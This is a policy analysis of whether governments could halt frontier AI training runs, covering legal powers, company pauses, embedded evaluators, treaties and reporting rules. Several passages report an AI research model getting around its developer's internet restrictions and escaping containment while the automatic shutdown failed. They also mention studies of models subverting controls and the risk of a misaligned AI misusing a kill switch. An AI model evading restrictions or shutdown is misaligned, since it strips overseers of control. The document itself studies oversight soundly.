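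Export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside it. An American company that uses American chips to train a model in Texas is not exporting anything. BIS could perhaps require licenses before foreign engineers worked on the most advanced models. That would slow some laboratories a great deal, but it would not stop a training run already under way.

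**Defense production orders.** The Defense Production Act is the best of the three for the two American runs, because the president could use the allocation power that Rozenshtein describes to turn both data centers over to defense work. The Pentagon would then have to find six months of useful work for 200,000 chips, since an order to leave them idle would be much harder to defend. Section 707 of the act also suits a halt because it protects a company from claims for damages when it complies with an order under the act, so the cloud company could cut off its customer without fearing a lawsuit over the broken contract.

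Section 708 of the act also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense under antitrust law. Without that defense, rival companies that agree to stop work together could face legal action. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), public support for a slowdown by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. But section 708 requires public meetings and a review by the attorney general, which would take much longer than a week.

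The Commission is no better placed to halt the runs. It can restrict a model's availability on the market or recall it, but its case for suspending the training of a new model is weak. It could threaten the developer of the rented run with the loss of European sales, but it has no comparable leverage over the other two.

The president lacks the authority to order a halt. He could still sign an allocation order on 7 December and leave the companies to challenge it in court, and some might obey while the courts decided. But this would be risky, because the order would rest on a strained reading of an old law. A new statute would be far safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines five principles for federal legislation, including embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement and "pacing the frontier". Amodei rejects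 a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Carrying it out: the pauses of 2026

The companies have shown this year that they can stop.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
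| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About 25 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the breach of Hugging Face. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time before letting them resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company admitted that the new security work had caused great cost and delay.

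The September pause began when a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run on 20 September and about five days later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming training of the model involved. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

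TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown of the affected run failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. That is a long delay when a model is breaking out of its test environment, but it hardly matters for a halt with a one-week deadline, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do about 3.6 × 10^23 operations in two and a half hours, less than half a percent of 10^26.

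OpenAI now has a faster tool. Its paper *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. The system connects every research *inference* job, meaning every job in which a model produces output, including the practice attempts that reinforcement learning depends on. Without these attempts, a reinforcement learning run would have nothing to learn from. In pretraining, the model reads text and its output isn't used, so if the rented run were a pretraining run at OpenAI, staff might have to end it through the ordinary job scheduler, which would still take only minutes.

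Anthropic's delay is a weaker precedent for stopping because it postponed a run that had not started. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is a better precedent for how far a halt sets a company back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the halt in the scenario lasts 26 weeks.

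In all of these pauses, the company chose the moment, the scope and the conditions for starting again, which it would not do under the halt. When an alert at OpenAI suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the company's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. None of the reporting rules gives an official a role in that procedure. They also didn't require OpenAI to prove that it had paused in September, although the Commission could have sent it questions.

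The ability to carry out a halt order is therefore only partial. The means of stopping a run exist and more or less work, but no government has a lawful way to trigger them. If the developer refused to stop, the cloud company could end the run on the computers it rents out, but only under an order that nobody clearly has the power to issue.

In practice, the two governments would probably ask companies to stop before ordering them to. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, as Condon notes, so they might agree to stop if their rivals did too. The arrangement could fail if even one company refused.

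### Who could check

After 14 December, both American developers would still use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models, so somebody would have to confirm that none of these jobs was a forbidden run. The outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let into their offices are best placed to do this.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has the widest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in the office. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it cannot publish some information, such as details of compute and training, and it offers evaluators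 deep access instead. METR's staff could therefore probably find out whether a run of 10^26 operations was still going, if they looked for one.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

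Two of the groups have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's controls. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly and has already used it. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo cannot reach a firm conclusion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither group's task includes counting operations. If both started work when they announced it in mid-November, Transluce would leave around Christmas and Apollo in mid-March, three months before the halt ended.

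Other companies may not have an outside auditor in place by the deadline to stop. The six signatories of the White House Accord have until 31 December to engage one, 17 days after that deadline.

The assessors report to the public and the company, and they are there because the company invited them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Gyges objected that a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic settled the details of the arrangement only a month later, and METR has since published criticism of the company's risk reporting, so the charge that METR cannot be independent looks too strong. The point about authority still holds, because if Anthropic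 decided to defy the halt, it could end METR's access the same day. That would at least serve as a warning, since METR could say publicly that it had been shut out.

Governments also have some investigative powers of their own. The Commission's testers can obtain the kind of access an employee has, but only to evaluate a model. In the United States, BIS can inspect premises and question people under oath to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. If the halt were based on an allocation order under that act, an inspection to enforce it would fit that purpose. But BIS has no team of inspectors who can read a cluster's job records, and no agreed method for telling a forbidden run from a permitted one.

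The grade here is "absent" because none of the assessors works for a government, most companies have no assessor with access comparable to METR's, and officials would have to build their own inspections from scratch. A more generous grader could call it "partial" because of METR.

### Staying stopped, and runs elsewhere

Six months is long enough for a developer to work around the order without breaking it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do a run of just under 10^26 operations in 29 days, so it could finish six of them before 14 June. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations, so those six might well include a frontier model. Anthropic's own delay suggests that the largest runs matter little by themselves. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026,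 *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The developer of the rented run could also copy its latest checkpoint to a data center in another country and continue from there. Export controls could in principle prevent this. A BIS rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of most closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but BIS announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The Commission could still keep the finished model out of the European market.

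The Chinese run would continue. The November rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, and the special measures proposed in 2024 might have closed some of their American cloud accounts, but neither affects chips the company already has at home. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The halt in the scenario would use up at least half of the American lead, and possibly all of it.

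People who favor slowing down disagree about whether one country should stop before the others. A report summarized by Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together under effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anybody safer. Lifland would accept that risk for a while. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if the talks fail. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start. Under Lifland's plan, the two countries would negotiate during the six months, so it would matter less that the order doesn't apply in China.

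Such talks would have some groundwork to build on. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei mentions an incident hotline between the two countries. A hotline would let Washington explain the halt and ask China to match it, but it would not let either side verify what the other was doing.

An international monitoring body could verify the halt if the United States and China both admitted its inspectors. Finland and Norway began an initiative for such a body in 2026. Beijing might accept inspectors from a neutral organization more readily than American ones, and Washington might likewise prefer them to Chinese ones. For this halt, the body would need trained staff and the right to enter the largest computing clusters, most of which are outside Finland and Norway. It would also have to cover developers in Britain, the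 Gulf and anywhere else outside American and EU control, since a training run could continue in any of those places.

The existing rules provide only slight, partial protection against resumption. The remote-access rule denies some new capacity to one group of foreign companies, and the Commission can reduce the profit from a model trained in defiance of the halt.

### What a treaty or a pause button would add

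Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would supply most of what the scenario lacks. A council led by the United States and China would govern it. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, so each government would have domestic authority to stop a run before it began.

The draft also deals with location and verification. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Members would then have to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Some arithmetic shows why 16 is a sensible number. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s do

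16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second,

so they would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could break the lower limit without anyone noticing, and could get nowhere near the upper one.

The agreement would also restrict research, to stop developers from making up for lost compute with better methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods, and members could respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and eventually other means of disrupting a project. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, and in the United States they would run into constitutional protection for speech.

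The draft would not have helped on 7 December. Its ban starts at a hundredth of the computation in the scenario's order, and moving millions of chips into monitored buildings would take far longer than a week. MIRI's team concedes that the political will is missing and that better algorithms would weaken the agreement. The team also expects other countries to join once they understand the risks, but gives little argument for this.

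*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* starts from the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines chip registries, customer checks and export controls with restrictions built into the chips:

- **FLOP caps** limit how much computation the hardware will do.
- **Offline licensing** makes a chip depend on a license that somebody has to renew.
- **Fixed sets** limit which other chips it can work with.
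- **Model locking** restricts which models it can run.

Offline licensing would change a halt more than anything else in either plan. Under today's rules, a run continues unless an official finds the legal authority to stop it and uses that authority in time. If chips needed a new license every month, the run would end if officials did nothing, and a developer could not avoid this by copying a checkpoint to other licensed chips. Governments could carry out the order without the cooperation of the developer or the cloud company.

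The paper acknowledges that some of its mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Even a finished design would help only slowly, because most of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips would first have to wear out or be returned for modification. An attacker who learned to forge or block licenses could shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with the forbidden runs. The paper's simpler proposals, such as creating a chip registry and giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, would be useful much sooner and would improve the grades for knowing and locating.

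The table sets the scenario's six functions against the existing rules. Entries marked "proposed" or "revoked" had no legal force in December 2026.

| Function | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | California's SB 53 | US cloud rules | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know of the run | Notice of models above 10^25 meant for the EU | Reports of planned runs above 10^26 | Nothing before release | Reports of foreign customers' runs (proposed) | Partial |
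| Locate machines and people | Only on request | Locations of large clusters | Nothing | Customer's identity and a contact (proposed) | Partial |
| Order a stop | Doubtful for a model not yet on sale | Nothing | Nothing without a court | Closing some foreign accounts (proposed) | Absent |
| Carry it out | Fines for the developer | Nothing | Penalty if a developer breaks its own framework | Cloud company cuts off access (proposed) | Partial |
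| Verify it | Access to a model under evaluation | Inspections possible under the underlying statute | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |
| Prevent resumption or relocation | Can bar the finished model from the EU | Nothing | Nothing | Licenses for chips abroad that serve Chinese companies (in force) | Partial |

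## Do reporting rules count as part of an off switch?

In the halt scenario, officials could learn about some training runs and find most of the machines, but they had no sound power to order a stop and no ready means of verifying one. The reporting rules help mainly with learning and finding. Someone who wants to count them as part of an off switch could argue like this:

1. To halt training runs, a government has to know who is training what.
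2. Reporting rules produce that knowledge, along with trained officials and legal definitions.
3. A government can add the authority to order a stop faster than it can build up the knowledge.

If so, the rules provide part of the capacity for a halt, whatever their drafters intended. The argument fits how MIRI uses the term "off switch". MIRI recommends starting to build one even if a halt isn't politically feasible yet, because the infrastructure could take years. All three premises are roughly true, but each needs qualifying.

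### Who needs reports?

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models offline worldwide without using any reporting rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that on 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

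The government had acted on a private tip. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials might reasonably think that tips are enough.

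But Fable 5 was already on sale, so everybody knew it existed. A half-trained research model may be unknown outside the company. A government could still order all companies to stop training runs above a certain size without knowing of any particular run. Without reports, though, it would struggle to find out whether anyone was disobeying and to enforce the order.

### What reporting leaves behind

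LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, argues that mandatory incident reports help close a large gap between what companies know and what governments know, and prepare governments for later events. But it finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. If these laws did not cover one of the year's best-known AI accidents, they produce too little knowledge to support the argument.

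The claim about trained officials is even weaker, at least in the United States. Officials learn much less from reading forms than from testing models. Rasser notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has conducted more than 40 evaluations, and it has agreements with the leading developers to test models before release. It did this with roughly 30 staff and no reporting law. The claim is stronger in the EU, because the AI Office hired its evaluators to enforce the same law that contains the notification duty.

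Legal definitions seem to carry over from earlier AI legislation to a proposed off switch. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, the same figure as in California's vetoed SB 1047. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and gives them 15 days to report an incident, and both of these figures also appear in SB 53.

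Reusing numbers from existing rules saves drafting time but can carry over their faults. At two dollars per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations on H100s, so the bill might miss some efficient frontier models of 2026. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more operations and the bill will miss more models.

### Authority by letter

The June order is good evidence that a government can find authority quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely used this tool. The whole process took about a day, whereas sending out the first survey of AI developers took 88 days.

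The government also acted before anyone had settled the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the flaw could make a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic said the flaw had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rasser argues that the government needs a credible body to check such claims and a proper legal power to respond to them, and that Congress should provide both together.

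Authority that the government can use within an afternoon may not hold up in court, though. When a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether this counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, which says an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central in February, when the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

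The letter also covered access to finished models. A similar letter about a model in training would not stop the run, because the developer's American staff could continue it.

Clear statutory authority takes much longer. California's legislature voted for a shutdown capability in 2024, and the state still doesn't have one. So the third premise is true for improvised authority over a company inclined to obey. But an off switch needs authority that would hold up against a company determined to finish its run, and the premise is probably false for that kind of authority.

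### The chain objection

People who want the full machinery for a halt have a more basic objection. Barnett and Scher say a halt has to be global, cover every dangerous stage from pretraining to deployment, and last for years. On this view, even excellent records of American runs achieve very little if developers in other countries carry on or nobody can tell whether the forbidden runs have ended. Barnett and colleagues found that every plan they examined requires substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, data center monitoring or limits on manufacturing, none of which a developer's own report provides.

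A toy calculation shows the force of this. Treat the six functions of a halt as independent, and say that each of the four "partial" ones works half the time and each of the two "absent" ones works one time in twenty. The chance that all six work is

0.5^4 × 0.05^2 ≈ 0.00016,

or 1 in 6,400. If perfect reporting made the first function certain, the chance would double to 1 in 3,200, which is still hopeless. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Improving one link hardly matters while another is close to zero.

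The same multiplication shows why reporting could matter later. If the other five functions each worked 90% of the time, perfect reporting would raise the overall chance from about 30% to 59%. So the rules help little now but would help a lot once a government had built the other functions. That is a reason to build the rules early only if the other functions are likely to follow, or if the rules get harder to build with time. Barnett and colleagues believe international chip tracking will get harder to build, and they want it to begin soon.

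Another reply is that some halts need fewer links. Barnett and Scher think a domestic American pause might be enough in the short term if the US lead is large, and that it could buy time to negotiate. A pause of a few months at a few known companies mostly doesn't need to account for foreign developers. It is also easier to check, because there are few sites to visit and many employees who would notice cheating. Leaving verification and relocation out of the toy calculation raises the chance of success from 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 160. If the government also has a power to order a stop that works half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 16.

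Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Anthropic's, and open-source ones less than a year behind. On that assumption, any ban would delay the problem only briefly, though the delay might help if society used it well.

The reply makes reporting rules seem less necessary, because a short domestic halt would involve famous companies that the government already knows how to contact. Reports would still help with the details, such as which runs are planned, which building they are in, and whether a company has another building that it hasn't mentioned.

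The chain objection is therefore correct that reporting rules by themselves provide almost no ability to stop a developer. But any off switch that works against an unwilling developer would need the information these rules collect, so they count as part of it, though not the part in shortest supply.

### Rules that can vanish

President Trump ended the 2023 reporting duty in a day, with a signature. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the same administration that ended mandatory reporting later used a kill switch against Anthropic and then suddenly reversed it. Voluntary sources of information can disappear even faster. Days after the executive order of 2 June, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

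Abolishing reporting matters even if the government that does it doesn't want a halt and could bring reporting back later, because governments can change their minds too fast to rebuild their records. On 2 June the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of frontier models, and ten days later it imposed a license requirement on two of them. Existing records are most valuable in cases like this, when an administration didn't expect to need them.

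The EU's notification duty and SB 53 are statutes, so they are more durable than orders, but a legislature can still repeal them. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would require transparency, audits and incident reports, create an emergency power, and preempt state law in three specific functions. Depending on how Congress words the preemption, the bill could create a federal stopping power and also end some of the reports that California now receives.

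Self-reporting is also a concern because a developer that reports honestly while it has little to fear has the most reason to hide a run when the government is considering stopping it. Penalties for false statements help somewhat. Independent sources help more, such as a cloud company's records, a list of clusters or an engineer who is willing to talk. A company can omit a run from its own report, but it is hard to stop its landlord, its electricity supplier and several hundred employees from revealing it.

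### Would companies become less candid?

Some writers go further and think that companies will stop disclosing information if it is used to halt them. Most published versions of this argument were written in reaction to the June shutdown, and they are predictions rather than findings.

- Scenarica, in *The Kill Switch*, a newsletter, gave a 35% chance to a future in which Congress passes nothing and companies cut their voluntary safety disclosures.
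- A comment on *The Once and Future Fable*, another LessWrong post, predicted "shadow development" by companies afraid of attracting the government's attention.
- Security experts in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) warned that developers might strip out abilities that defenders rely on.

An older concern is that incident reports could expose companies to lawsuits. The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised it in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, and also said that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use. A representative of The Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk of lawsuits because it helps a company show that it acted reasonably.

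The incentive is real, but it varies with the type of report. Stating a run's size, start date and address takes little candor, because an inspector could check them. Candor matters for reports of accidents and near misses, where an engineer has to decide whether something odd is worth writing down. Aviation deals with this by keeping the reports separate from the enforcer. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* describes how American pilots send near-miss reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Accidents and deliberate violations are not protected.

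AI law could copy this division. Notices of runs could go to the office that can order a halt, and reports of near misses could go to a separate body that can't punish anyone. The second body would still have to pass on warnings of imminent danger, so developers would not be fully protected. So far, the chilling effect is hard to see. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July, a month after the government shut down its rival's models, and disclosed more incidents in October.

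### Paperwork in place of power

A third, political objection is that voters and legislators who see companies filing reports may believe somebody is in charge and stop asking for a power to intervene. California offers some support for this. After the governor vetoed a bill with shutdown clauses, the legislature passed a reporting law without them, and discussion of shutdowns died down for a year.

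After the incidents of the summer, half of American adults said that AI development should pause, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. California's governor then asked for a shutdown power, although SB 53 was already in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the new Congress meets. Reporting does not seem to have satisfied the demand for such powers, though accidents did far more than reports to create it. The objection that reporting rules weaken this demand would be more convincing if accidents became rare.

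The next Congress may test this objection. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), the head of a safety advocacy group asks for both the AI Kill Switch Act and a separate AI Incident Reporting Act. If legislators passed only the reporting act and declared the problem solved, the objection would have been right.

### Supporters of reporting who reject a halt

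Many people who want AI developers to report don't want to stop AI development. The benefits described in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) all assume that development continues. The paper argues that reports would help developers write emergency plans, audit themselves and screen customers. It also argues that reporting would lead to a stronger safety culture, like aviation's, and make developers less tempted to neglect safety in order to move faster.

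The national security proposal comes closer to an off switch. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause, but this would address only that incident and wouldn't stop the next training run. Similarly, BIS wanted its quarterly reports for defense planning, not to support a halt.

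People in these camps can fairly object to reuse of the reports. A company that agreed to help the military plan its supplies could object if officials used the same reports to shut it down, and so could a legislator who voted only for transparency. A government that wants to use the reports this way should get a law that explicitly allows it, even though that will mean a political fight.

They can also point out that a switch is dangerous in itself. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes mandatory kill switches on these grounds. Barnett and Scher share part of the worry, and list among the problems for researchers to solve the possibility that hackers or a misaligned AI could use the switch to turn off other systems. The June shutdown also did harm. Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business,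 and CEPA says the order hurt the defenders it was supposed to help. A halt to training would harm customers much less, because they don't yet depend on the model being trained.

The most developed alternative comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than capability does. They criticize both the AI executives who think superintelligence will sweep institutions aside and the industry's critics who share that belief and so focus on slowing capabilities. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defenses that work anyway. Alignment is only one part of these defenses. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected part, and also want serious institutional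 reform.

This is a good argument against making a halt the main defense. If an equally capable open model arrives within a year, a hospital needs secure computers whether or not the government paused a training run. The argument is weaker against being able to halt at all, because Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and resilience takes time to build. They also want better evidence on whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, but outsiders can't easily run such tests on models that companies keep in-house. Reports from developers could provide that evidence, so even someone who puts resilience first has a reason to support reporting.

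### The smallest legal changes

Reporting is not the scarcest part of an off switch, so the changes that would add the most capacity are mostly not new reporting duties. Changes rank higher below if they need only a few sentences of law and would matter in a short domestic halt.

| Rank | Change | Function it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add training runs to an emergency shutdown power | Ordering a stop, and a legal basis for verifying it |
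| 2 | Make the order bind cloud companies and data center operators | Carrying it out |
| 3 | Require notice before a run starts, with its dates, building and a contact | Knowing and locating |
| 4 | Require a license to send large models' checkpoints abroad | Preventing relocation |

The AI Kill Switch Act already contains most of what an order about training runs would need. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, about four times the daily rent on 100,000 H100s. The Secretary would also have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, inspection or similar means.

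But the bill's list of actions covers stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting a system down. Stopping inference would end reinforcement learning on a released model, but not the pretraining of a new one. The power also applies only after an incident. Congress could add "suspend training" to the list, extend the power to models that companies use only in-house, and let the Secretary act on a "credible risk", a phrase the bill uses elsewhere. The EU could make an equivalent change by adding to Article 93 that mitigation can include suspending the training of a model that isn't on the market yet.

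Rasser suggests limits that would make such a power easier to defend. The agency would review an acute threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. If the review began at the start of a 29-day run and took the full 72 hours, 26 days of the run would remain. The agency would need more staff, and Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

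An order that binds only the developer works only if the developer obeys. One more clause could extend the order to cloud companies and anyone else who supplies the computing power, and protect them from claims for breach of contract. This change ranks below the first because a cloud company can't carry out an order until someone has the power to issue it.

**Notice before the start.** The EU would have to amend Article 52 to make dates and addresses compulsory, but the Commission could start asking for them now. In the United States, BIS could collect the same facts with a new survey, but a statute would be harder to revoke. This change would be a higher priority for a longer halt, when officials have to worry about companies they don't know about.

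Requiring a license to export checkpoints may be the easiest change, because it probably needs no new statute. Rozenshtein considers model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself, and BIS could impose the requirement by letter. It would stop an American developer from lawfully finishing its training run in another country, but it wouldn't affect a foreign developer's own run. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't prevent frontier AI from spreading, although the United States could regulate it better at home. No small change to American or European law would give either government authority over a data center in China.
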